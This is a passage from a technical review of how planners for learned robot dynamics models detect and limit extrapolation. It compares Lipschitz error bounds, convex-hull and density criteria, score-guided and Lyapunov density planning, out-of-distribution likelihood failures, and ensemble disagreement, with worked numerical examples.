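These comparisons separate the effect of staying in the trusted domain from the effect of using the distance bound, which the earlier experiment had combined. On the quadrotor, staying in the trusted domain was enough for accurate flight. The average deviation was 0.0052 with the average training error and 0.0046 with the distance bound, but only the distance bound gave a reliable estimate of how large the deviation could become.

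The last row is the most relevant to extrapolation. In that row, the bound grows as the planner moves away from the data, but it still failed in nearly every run. Chou and colleagues had estimated $L$ only inside the trusted domain, and the error changed more steeply outside it. Applying the bound far from the data therefore means extrapolating $L$ too.

### Where the guarantee is weak

The method assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Suppose two recordings differ by 0.001 in their inputs, and sensor noise makes their outcomes differ by 0.01. Their slope is about 10, far above the limit of 1, although the model may be good. If the inputs are identical and the outcomes differ, the slope is infinite. In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022), Knuth, Chou and colleagues address random systems by learning a disturbance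 bound that covers both noise and model error. They tested this approach on a real quadrotor and a wheeled robot.

Even without noise, impacts can leave a model's error with no finite Lipschitz constant. A ball that just clears the edge of a table and one that just clips it end up with very different velocities, and if the model smooths over this jump, its error jumps there instead.

The samples used to estimate $L$ must also be independent draws from the region. Knuth and colleagues could query a simulator at any state and control. But a working robot's data comes as trajectories, in which each state closely resembles the one before it, and the robot may be unable to safely visit the states that a random draw would select.

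Also, the extreme value theorem describes the limit of infinitely large batches, and real batches are finite. Passing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test means only that the test found no clear misfit. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that unless every possible input has been sampled, the data can give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant, not an upper one, because a steeper slope may lie between the samples.

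For the arm, Knuth and colleagues estimated $L$ from 275 samples. If the error rises steeply in a patch that fills a thousandth of the region, there is a 76% chance that 275 independent samples all miss the patch. The fitted distribution would then not reflect the steep rise, and the test would most likely pass.

Adding samples improves the estimate slowly when there are many inputs. In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), the worst-case bound on the probability of a bad estimate shrinks as $\exp(-n\kappa'\delta^{2d-1})$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $\delta$ the tolerance, $d$ the number of inputs and $\kappa'$ a constant that depends on $d$. Halving the tolerance while keeping the bound the same takes $2^{2d-1}$ times as many samples, which is 8 times for two inputs and about 8 million times for the twelve inputs of the first quadrotor.

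### What counts as close

A distance between states combines differences in position, angle and force, so it depends on the units. Suppose one recorded state differs from a new state only by 0.10 metres in position, and another only by 0.05 radians in angle. The second is closer if angles are measured in radians, but switching to degrees makes its distance 2.9, so the first becomes closer.

The bound is valid in either system of units, since $L$ changes with them, but it can be much looser in one than the other. In the first quadrotor's training data, positions run from −1 to 1 and angles from about −0.16 to 0.16 radians, so a gap of 0.1 is a twentieth of the range of positions but nearly a third of the range of angles. Rescaling each variable by its spread is a common remedy, but it magnifies differences in a variable that hardly varied in the data, and the robot may be least sensitive to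 that variable.

The choice of representation has a similar effect in world models that work from images. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) measured how well distance from the training data predicted planning failure for LeWorldModel on Push-T, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance scored 0.76 in the encoder's intermediate features. With the same images and training data, it scored 0.44 in the final latent state, which the planner uses, and so was no better than guessing there.

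Fang and colleagues then trained a model to preserve the relative distances between intermediate features in its latent state. They split the test episodes in half by how far each recorded expert trajectory was, on average, from the training data. On TwoRoom, with goals 50 steps away, planning success rose from 41.2% to 61.0% in the farther half and from 74.8% to 87.0% in the nearer half. They also changed the term that keeps the encoder from mapping all images to one point, so preserving distances may account for only part of the gain.

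A distance check also requires the world model's training data, which a deployed robot usually no longer has, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*. They instead look for unfamiliar objects in the model's own predictions, where such objects tend to warp or vanish within a few frames.

### How many points it takes to cover a space

A small bound requires small gaps between data points, and the number of points needed grows very fast with the number of input variables. In *SurCo* (2022), a dataset $\delta$-covers a space if every point of the space lies within $\delta$ of a data point. The covering number is the smallest number of points that achieves this.

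For a cube with sides of length 1, two simple calculations bracket it. Balls of radius $\delta$ around $N$ points must together have at least the volume of the cube, so

$$N \ge \frac{1}{V_d\,\delta^d}, \qquad V_d = \frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(d/2+1)},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. In the other direction, one can cut the cube into smaller cubes whose corners are within $\delta$ of their centres and put a point in each. That takes $\lceil \sqrt d/(2\delta) \rceil^d$ points. The table uses $\delta = 0.1$.

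| Inputs | System with that many | At least | A grid needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | | 32 | 64 |
| 3 | | 239 | 729 |
| 6 | | 194,000 | 4.8 million |
| 12 | First quadrotor | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 14 | Arm | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 8.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 24 | Rope | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10³³ |

The quadrotor's 9 million training points can't have come close to covering the box to within 0.1, but they didn't have to. With $\epsilon = 0.134$ and an estimated $L$ of 0.216, the formula $\epsilon = Lb + e$ allows gaps of up to 0.62, nearly a third of the range of each position. The bound was small mainly because the model's error varied slowly.

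*SurCo* considers a predictor that copies the outcome of the nearest recorded case, which makes it possible to estimate how much less data the learned model needs. To be accurate within $\epsilon$, this predictor needs a recorded case within $\epsilon/L'$ of every point in the space, where $L'$ is the Lipschitz constant of the response itself. The quadrotor's next position changes one for one with its current position, so $L'$ is at least 1. A learned model with negligible training error, and whose error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.2, can reach the same accuracy with gaps five times as wide. In twelve dimensions, that reduces the number of points needed by a factor of about $5^{12}$, or 244 million.

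The arm's 2,475 points covered far less. They came from an expert's movements and small random variations on them, so the trusted domain was a thin region around those movements, and the planner's guarantees did not extend to the rest of the arm's range.

### Inside or outside the convex hull

Extrapolation can also be defined without choosing a radius. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), among others, calls a prediction interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation if it lies outside. Changing the units of a variable doesn't change whether a point is inside the hull.

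Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition stops being useful in high dimensions. They cite a theorem that if $N$ points are drawn uniformly at random from a $d$-dimensional ball, then as $d$ grows, a new point from the same ball almost certainly falls outside their convex hull if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and inside if $N$ is above it. Taken at face value, this threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and $10^{13}$ for 100.

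Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in image data. Using features from a trained network, they picked dimensions at random and checked how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 dimensions, the share was 90% to 95% on three standard datasets. With 30, it was 14%, 0% and 1%. The full representation has 512 dimensions, and the networks still classify the test images well, so falling outside the hull can't be a sign that a prediction is wrong. They conclude that the field needs a geometric definition of extrapolation that tracks performance better.

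Curvature makes the hull unreliable even when the data vary in only a few ways. Suppose a one-metre arm swings in a full circle and the position of its hand is recorded at every degree. A hand position halfway between two recordings is only 9 millimetres from the data but falls outside the hull, because the hull's edge runs straight between neighbouring recordings. The centre of the circle is inside the hull, although it is a metre from every recording and the hand can never reach it. Using simulated data on a one-dimensional curve, Balestriero and colleagues confirmed that the number of samples needed for new points to fall inside the hull depends on how many dimensions the curve bends through.

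Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that one should straighten out the data before checking whether test points fall inside the training hull. He trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Compressing the layer's 128 values to between four and eight preserved the classification accuracy, and nearly all test images fell inside the training hull in this compressed space.

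Compression can also move points from outside a hull to inside it. Balestriero and colleagues had shown this with the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others. When the corners were plotted in two dimensions, all eight common methods they tried put some corners inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that the compressed numbers retain the information the classifier uses, but not that the same points are inside the hull after compression.

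His other result doesn't depend on settling that. With 16 compressed dimensions, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predicted a correct classification. Distance was the better predictor, and the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. The networks misclassified test images far from the training data more often, even when those images were inside the hull. Some distance measures gave a different pattern for a group of poorly performing networks. These networks are all classifiers, and a dynamics model could behave differently.

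In low dimensions, the hull has the opposite problem of including too much. Knuth and colleagues took the training data for their two-dimensional test system from an L-shaped region. The hull of an L includes much of its empty corner, so a plan can cut across from one arm to the other, through states that the training data doesn't cover, without leaving the hull. A limit on distance to the nearest training point excludes most of that corner. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) argues more generally that a model may predict better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a sparse area inside it, but maintains that points outside are usually harder in practice.

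A trusted domain therefore defines extrapolation more usefully than the hull does, since a point is outside when the estimated error there is too large to plan with. But the boundary depends on the model and the units as well as on the data. One training point is also enough to include everything within $r$ of it in the domain, even if that point has no neighbours. An estimate of data density would distinguish an isolated training point from one with many neighbours.

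## Modelling the density of the training data

In *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed that the density of the training data is closely related to distance from the data. They used this relationship to build a planner called Score-Guided Planning.

### From distance to density

Suh and colleagues start from half the squared distance to the nearest training point and smooth it so that other nearby points count too. Up to a constant, the smoothed distance is

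$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $x$ is a state and action together, the $x_i$ are the $N$ training points, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of smoothing. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the nearest point dominates the sum and the formula gives back half the squared distance.

If $k$ training points all lie at distance $r$, the formula gives $r^2/2 - \sigma^2 \log k$. With $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, one training point gives 0.125 and a hundred give 0.079, which is also the value for a single point at distance 0.40.

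Now blur the data by replacing each training point with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$ and averaging the Gaussians. In $n$ dimensions, this gives the density

$$p_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N(2\pi\sigma^2)^{n/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

It contains the same sum. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\sigma^2$ gives

$$-\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x) = d_\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma^2 \log N + \frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

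The last two terms don't depend on $x$, so reducing the smoothed distance is the same as increasing the blurred density. The Lipschitz bound on model error also holds with the smoothed distance in place of the exact one.

### Learning which way the data lie

Computing this density exactly takes a pass through the whole dataset for every imagined state. A network could estimate it faster, but a gradient-based planner needs the slope of the density. A network can match a function closely and still get its slope badly wrong. For instance, adding $0.01\cos(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Suh and colleagues therefore train a network to output the slope directly.

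The gradient of the log density, known as the score, is

$$\nabla_x \log p_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(\sum_i w_i(x)\,x_i - x\right),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for closer training points. It points from $x$ towards a weighted average of the data nearby. The network can learn it without anyone computing the weights.

1. Pick a recorded state-action pair $x$.
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $x'$.
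3. Train the network to output $(x - x')/\sigma^2$, given only $x'$ and $\sigma$.

Several recorded pairs could have produced the same $x'$, so the output with the lowest squared error is an average over them. That average is the gradient above. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, are trained on the same task.

The planner then looks for actions that maximise

$$\sum_t \left[\, r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(s_t,a_t) \,\right],$$

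where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the density term. It unrolls the actions in the learned dynamics model, works out how each action affects the reward and density of every later step, and adjusts all the actions together with Adam. This is the optimiser that failed completely on Half-cheetah in the experiments of Boney and colleagues, where nothing kept it near the data.

During the search, $\sigma$ decreases in stages. Suh and colleagues prove that if the planner maximised density alone, with exact gradients and $\sigma$ falling to zero, it would almost surely end at a training point. A wide blur can lead it elsewhere. For the one-metre arm from earlier, whose recorded hand positions form a circle, any $\sigma$ above about 0.71 metres makes the blurred density highest at the centre, which the hand can never reach. If the blur is very narrow, the training noise covers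 only a thin shell around the data, and the network's output is unreliable everywhere else. Suh and colleagues suggest keeping $\sigma$ between 0.05 and 0.3 after normalising the variables.

### Planning with the learned gradient

In their largest test, a planner must move a dot to a goal. Each observation is a 32 by 32 image of the dot, and each command is also a 32 by 32 image, which the simulator averages into a single movement. The planner must therefore choose 15,360 numbers for a 15-step plan. The table compares the cost each planner predicted with the cost of executing its plan.

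| Planner | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score-Guided Planning | 87.61 | 124.72 |
| Gradient-based, no penalty | 0.80 | 1,862.06 |
| Gradient-based, ensemble penalty | 4,031.54 | 1,380.41 |
| CEM, ensemble penalty | 2,244.72 | 2,901.95 |

Without a penalty, the planner exploited the model and found a plan with a predicted cost near zero. The density term kept the predicted and actual costs fairly close. The ensemble planners failed differently, since even their predicted costs were high. Suh and colleagues attribute the gradient-based planner's failure to local minima and CEM's to the number of variables. The comparison therefore shows that ensemble disagreement was hard to minimise in this task, but not how well it tracks model error.

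A real-robot experiment used a model trained on about 100 demonstrations of pushing a box, or 750 transitions in total. The state included the positions of markers on the box, which stay a fixed distance apart. When the planner ignored density, the predicted distances between markers changed, as if the box were deforming. With the density term, the predicted markers kept their arrangement, and the final cost was 8 to 9, depending on the goal, compared with 36 to 61 without it. These are averages over five trials per goal, and the differences are far larger than the reported spread.

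Results were more mixed on nine datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline reinforcement learning. Score-Guided Planning beat MOPO on seven of the nine, with an average score of 52.9 against 31.2. MOPO penalises uncertainty estimated from an ensemble, but the two methods also choose actions differently, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Conservative Q-learning, which uses no dynamics model, averaged 59.3. On a dataset from a moderately skilled walking robot, Score-Guided Planning scored 36.2, while imitating the recorded actions scored 75.3.

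In the simplest and most informative test, an agent on a plane moves exactly as commanded, except in a hole where it gets stuck, and the training data contain nothing from the hole. Every model in an ensemble learned the rule that holds elsewhere, so the models agreed inside the hole too, and the planner sent the agent into it. Score-Guided Planning steered the agent around the hole. Suh and colleagues also varied $\beta$ and measured the model error along the executed path. With a weak density term, the path went through the hole and the errors were large, while with a very strong one the errors were small but the agent made little progress towards the goal.

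If the hole had been ordinary ground, the density term would still have forced the detour, and the ensemble's plan to cross would have been correct. The training data has the same density in both cases, so density cannot distinguish them. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that discouraging extrapolation is a limitation when a network has learned a rule that holds beyond its data.

Because the density term applies to one state-action pair at a time, it allows new combinations of familiar pairs. From demonstrations along two crossing diagonals, the planner planned a route that began on one diagonal and ended on the other, although no demonstration had followed that route.

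### Familiar states that lead out of the data

A car can be at a familiar position and speed and still be too close to a wall to stop. A density check on the current state and action would not flag this, and by the time the density drops, the car may have no familiar action left. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by scoring each action according to the states it can lead to.

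They give an example in which an agent moves along the whole numbers, each action is the size of its step, and the planner prefers larger steps to the right. Here is the version for a planner that looks two steps ahead, with one free parameter set to 100.

| Position | Recorded actions | Density of each |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Stay | 1/6 |
| −1 | Left | 1/6 |
| 0 | Left, right | 1/6 |
| 1 | Right | 1/6 |
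| 2 | 100 different actions | 1/600 |

From position 0, going right twice meets a density threshold of 1/6 and earns more reward than going left, so the planner goes right. At position 1, the only recorded action is to go right again. The agent then reaches position 2, where no action has a density above 1/600. If it had gone left, it could have stopped at −2 and kept a density of 1/6 forever. A planner that looks three steps ahead would avoid this mistake, but Kang and colleagues show that a planner with any fixed horizon fails on some longer version of the example.

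Their solution is to assign every state-action pair the value

$$G(s_0,a_0) = \min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ -\log P(s_t,a_t),$$

where $P$ is the density of the training data. The maximum picks out the least familiar moment of a whole future trajectory, and the minimum chooses the later actions that make this moment as familiar as possible. In the example, going left from 0 has the value $-\log(1/6) = 1.79$, and going right has $-\log(1/600) = 6.40$.

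One can compute $G$ by starting from $-\log P$ and repeatedly applying

$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'} G(s',a')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows. At first, going right from 0 and going right from 1 both have the value 1.79. The first update raises the value at 1 to 6.40, because position 2 offers nothing better. The second passes 6.40 back to position 0.

If $G$ is exact and the agent takes only actions for which $G \le -\log c$, it will always have another action available with density at least $c$. The size of the region where this is possible depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues worked through an example of a system that spirals outwards without control. With data from small random actions, the system could stay only in a tiny part of the densest region, whereas with data from a noisy stabilising controller, it could stay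 in most of that region.

In practice, Kang and colleagues estimate $P$ with one network and train another to approximate $G$ from the recorded transitions. The updates use the next states in the data, so they don't rely on the dynamics model that $G$ is meant to protect. However, the guarantee weakens as the networks' errors grow. It also concerns only density, and they state that being in-distribution does not ensure an accurate prediction. To derive a bound on reward, they assume that the error caused by the model shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{P}$. Kim and Oh used the same square-root relationship for counts, and here too the experiments don't test it.

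The experiments compared the Lyapunov constraint with a plain density constraint, an ensemble constraint and no constraint in controlling a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient's blood glucose. The Lyapunov constraint performed best on all three tasks over five training seeds, with each method using its best threshold. On the hopping task, a loose threshold let the robot fall, a moderate one let it reach the goal, and a strict one made it stand still, which was familiar from the training data but did not accomplish the task.

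Two experimental choices probably favoured the Lyapunov constraint. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the plain density constraint could not rule out actions that would lead out of the data later. For the robot and the lander, before training $G$, Kang and colleagues manually assigned low density to states where an episode had ended early, and the plain density constraint does not seem to have received this information. They then used the rate of these early endings to measure how often each method left the data.

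### A barrier around the data

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, pursue the same aim with camera images. They train a network $B$ to be positive on latent states from safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere, and limit how fast $B$ may fall. The limit tightens as $B$ approaches zero, so $B$ never goes from positive to negative if the limit is always met. At each step, a filter replaces an existing controller's command with the closest one that meets the limit.

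Training $B$ requires examples from outside the demonstration data, so Castañeda and colleagues generate them. They take recorded states, choose actions that the demonstrator was unlikely to take, and use the learned dynamics model to predict the result one step ahead. However, this model has the least training data for those actions.

The filter was tested on a robot that had to avoid an obstacle and on a car in a corridor. The two controllers ignored the obstacle and the walls, respectively. In the table, the amount of change is the sum of squared differences between the original and filtered commands.

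| Filter | Robot: time in collision | Robot: change to commands | Car: time in collision | Car: change to commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 0 | 81.00% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.28% | 109.2 | 1.56% | 278.1 |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.48% | 189.1 | 8.78% | 750.8 |
| Ensemble, best threshold | 42.88% | 52.7 | 78.60% | 42.8 |

For the robot, time in collision includes time spent outside the room. The density filter prevented most collisions but changed the commands much more, and it had the advantage of using the true state instead of images. The ensemble filter hardly helped at any threshold that Castañeda and colleagues report.

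The demonstrations contain no collisions, so a car that hits a wall has certainly left the training data. But a car can also leave the data without hitting anything, so these figures measure safety better than coverage. The barrier also provides no guarantee, because training enforces its conditions only at sampled points.

### Reconstruction loss as a penalty

*Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025) tests a simpler signal on DINO-WM, a world model that takes its latent states from DINOv2, a large pretrained image encoder. DINO-WM keeps the encoder's parameters fixed and trains only the part that predicts the next latent state. The paper adds a second network to DINO-WM and calls the combination WM-VAE.

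The added network is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses its input into a few random variables and then reconstructs it. Jing and Boularias train it on latent states from the same images as the world model. It should reconstruct similar states well and unfamiliar ones poorly, so they use the reconstruction loss, the mean squared difference between input and output, as a measure of novelty. The planner, CEM, minimises

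$$L = L_g + w\sum_i L_r(z_i),$$

where $L_g$ is the squared distance from the last predicted state to the goal, $L_r(z_i)$ is the reconstruction loss of predicted state $z_i$, and $w$ is the penalty weight.

Reconstruction loss is only loosely related to density. A VAE's training objective bounds the likelihood of its input, but the bound includes a term for how unusual the compressed code is, and the penalty used in planning leaves that term out. The penalty also ignores the action, so if an unfamiliar action leads the model to predict a familiar-looking state, the loss is low even if the prediction is wrong.

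Jing and Boularias tested the planner on three simulated tasks: pushing a pile of small particles, pushing a rope, and moving a cloth. They trained on small sets of random actions, with 100 trajectories each for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. They measured outcomes by the Chamfer distance, which combines the distances from each particle in the final scene to the closest one in the goal scene, and from each particle in the goal scene to the closest one in the final scene. Lower is better, and the scale differs between tasks.

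| Task | No penalty (DINO-WM) | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granular | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline results, which use the best weight for each task, are reductions from 0.391 to 0.362 for the particles (7%), from 1.394 to 1.014 for the rope (27%) and from 9.228 to 5.372 for the cloth (42%). A weight of 0.25 for every task would still have improved all three, though the reduction for the rope would have been 18%.

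Each figure is an average over only five scenes, and Jing and Boularias report no error bars. The cloth results suggest considerable noise. Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.375 increases the distance by 2.9, and raising it again to 0.5 lowers it by 2.1. A real effect of the weight would probably be smoother. Choosing the best of four weights on the test scenes also inflates the improvement, for the same reason that a planner's chosen plan tends to perform worse than predicted.

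In the penalty's favour, 11 of the 12 results with a positive weight beat DINO-WM on the same task. But the four results for each task share one baseline, so if DINO-WM scored poorly by chance on its five cloth scenes, all four weights would look good by comparison. Jing and Boularias also observed that the predicted images matched the real ones better when the penalty was on. They did not measure whether states with a higher reconstruction loss had larger prediction errors.

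### Unfamiliar inputs with high density

All of these methods assume that unfamiliar inputs receive low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that unfamiliar inputs can receive higher density than familiar ones. They trained Glow, a network that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers.

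The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the unfamiliar house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes the density roughly $10^{994}$ times as high for the house numbers. When Glow was trained on pictures of clothing, handwritten digits likewise averaged 1.833 and new pictures of clothing 2.958. Two other kinds of generative model, one of them a VAE, behaved the same way. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 images than to new house numbers.

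Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the location and variance of the data. For example, suppose the training data have 100 independent variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian model fits them perfectly. A second dataset has the same means but a standard deviation of 0.5. The log density of a point is $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, which averages −50 for the training data and −12.5 for the second dataset, leaving out the constant. The model therefore gives the unfamiliar points a density about $10^{16}$ times as high, because they lie closer to the centre.

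### Likely is not the same as typical

Yet this Gaussian model would almost never generate a point from the second dataset. Those points lie about 5 units from the centre, while the model's samples lie about 10 units out ($\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions). The density is higher near the centre, but that region has so little volume that few samples fall there. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) propose that deep generative models behave similarly. They point out that a model trained on the clothing pictures assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one.

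They therefore test whether the density of an input is typical, meaning close to the average for the training data. The test rejects an input if

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| > \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data and held-out data set the threshold $\epsilon$. In the Gaussian example, $-\log p$ has a standard deviation of about 7 on the training data, and the unfamiliar points fall more than five standard deviations below the average. A test for low density alone would accept them, whereas this one rejects them.

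An unusual input can still have a typical density. Suppose one of the 100 variables has the value 10 and all the others are 0, as might happen with a faulty sensor. This point is exactly 10 units from the centre, so it passes the test, although a value ten standard deviations from the mean should practically never occur. Nalisnick and colleagues report that the test detected several of the difficult image collections, but that its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between generative models. The test can also average over a batch of inputs, which makes small differences easier to detect, but a planner often needs to assess a single predicted state.

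How the gap between likely and typical affects a planner depends on how the planner uses density. A constraint that only rejects low values would let through something like the all-black image, and a reward for density would favour it. Score-Guided Planning is partly protected because, with a narrow blur, the exact density peaks at the training points, but its learned gradient is only an approximation.

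### Density depends on the description

Density also depends on which variables describe the state. Suppose a cart's recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 2 m/s, so the density is 0.5 at every speed in that range. If the cart weighs 2 kilograms, its kinetic energy in joules is $v^2$, and the density of the same recordings over energy is $1/(4v)$. This is 2.5 at 0.1 m/s and only 0.125 at 2 m/s. A density threshold of 0.2 accepts every recording when the state is described by speed, but rejects the 37.5% of recordings above 1.25 m/s when it is described by energy.

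In general, if an invertible function $f$ converts one description $x$ into another, $z = f(x)$, then

$$p_x(x) = p_z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second factor measures how much $f$ stretches space near $x$. A change of units stretches space equally everywhere, so it doesn't change how points rank by density. The ranking can change when the stretching varies, as it does when converting speed to energy.

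Glow computes its densities with this formula, so Nalisnick and colleagues could examine the two factors separately. In the transformed variables, the house numbers had slightly lower density than the CIFAR-10 images, as they should, but their larger stretching factor gave them higher density overall. Stretching can't be the full explanation, though, because the researchers also trained a version that stretched all images equally, and it still gave the house numbers higher density.

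A world model's encoder determines how the data are represented. Fang and colleagues found that distance from the training data predicted planning failure when measured in one layer of an encoder but not in another. How well a density estimate predicts failure could also depend on the layer.

### Correcting the density

The ratio of two densities does not depend on how the data are described, because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) takes a similar approach to the image results. It reports that generative models give simpler images higher likelihood, and corrects for this with an estimate of each image's complexity. The corrected score resembles a likelihood ratio, and it detected unfamiliar images about as well as the best methods of the time, or better.

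Other methods change how the model learns. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) finds that the likelihood a model assigns to unfamiliar images depends on its prior, the distribution it assumes for its internal variables. It also describes outlier exposure, which adds selected unfamiliar data to training and lowers the likelihood the model assigns to them. The artificial negative examples of Castañeda and colleagues serve a similar purpose. The results of both methods depend on whether the chosen examples resemble what the system later encounters.

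These failures and corrections come from image datasets. Kang and colleagues estimated densities over at most 15 variables, where the gap between the most likely points and typical ones is much smaller than in an image with 3,072 variables. Latent states can have many more than 15, so the image results are a reason to check a density estimate for such states against measured prediction errors before a planner relies on it.

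Like a count, even a perfect density estimate does not reflect what the dynamics model has learned from the data. An ensemble reflects this because it compares the predictions of several models.

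## Ensemble disagreement compared with measured model error

Ensemble members differ only through randomness in their training, such as different starting weights or a different resample of the recordings. Near the data, training fits every member to the same recorded outcomes, so their predictions are close together. Away from the data, the predictions depend on the starting weights and the form of the model. They often diverge there, but training does not ensure this.

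### Why members can agree and still be wrong

Suppose each ensemble member is a straight line fitted to a resample of 100 recordings of the cart. The pushes are spread evenly between 0 and 5 newtons, and the resulting speeds have a random scatter of 0.05 m/s. The members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.005 m/s at 2.5 newtons and 0.020 m/s at 8 newtons, so disagreement is correctly higher for the stronger push, where the prediction is less certain.

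With 10,000 recordings over the same range, the two figures fall to 0.0005 and 0.0020. The members now agree more closely at 8 newtons than they did in the middle of the smaller dataset, although there are still no recordings above 5 newtons. If the wheels slip at 8 newtons and the real speed is 0.3 m/s below the line, the error is the same with either dataset. The ensemble of Suh and colleagues failed in the same way when all its members applied the rule for open ground to the hole.

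For $N$ members that predict $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_N$ for one state variable, with mean $\bar\mu$ and true value $y$,

$$\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average squared error, and the last term is their disagreement. If the system is deterministic, large disagreement guarantees a large average error, because the members can't all be right. The average error can still be large when disagreement is small, because the error that the members share can have any size. For the slipping cart with 10,000 recordings, the shared error contributes 0.09 to the average squared error, and the disagreement contributes 0.000004.

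Experiments are needed to determine how often ensemble members share a large error. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) compared six ensemble scores with the models' actual errors.

### Six scores from one ensemble

In these ensembles, member $i$ outputs a Gaussian distribution $P_i$ over the next state, with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. The last column of the table gives each formula's value for three members that predict a single state variable, with means of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7 and standard deviations $\sigma_i$ of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

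| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum predicted variance | $\max_i \lVert\Sigma_i\rVert_F$ | 0.04 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | $\max_{i,j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert_2$ | 0.70 |
| Ensemble variance | $\frac1N\sum_i(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2)-\bar\mu^2$ | 0.107 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Square root of the ensemble variance | 0.33 |
| Log-likelihood variance | $\mathrm{Var}_i\left[\log P_i(s')\right]$ | 2.4 to 94 |
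| Leave-one-out divergence | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\Vert\,P_{-i})$ | 0.96 to 9.2 |

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\Sigma_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. MOPO uses the maximum predicted variance, and MOReL, another offline method, uses the maximum pairwise difference.

The maximum predicted variance is the largest estimate of the system's randomness from any ensemble member, and it does not measure how much the members differ. The simulators in these tests are deterministic, but the measure can still be informative because a network trained by maximum likelihood also raises its predicted variance where its mean fits the data badly. The ensemble variance combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by adding the average predicted variance (0.020 in the example) to the spread of the means (0.087).

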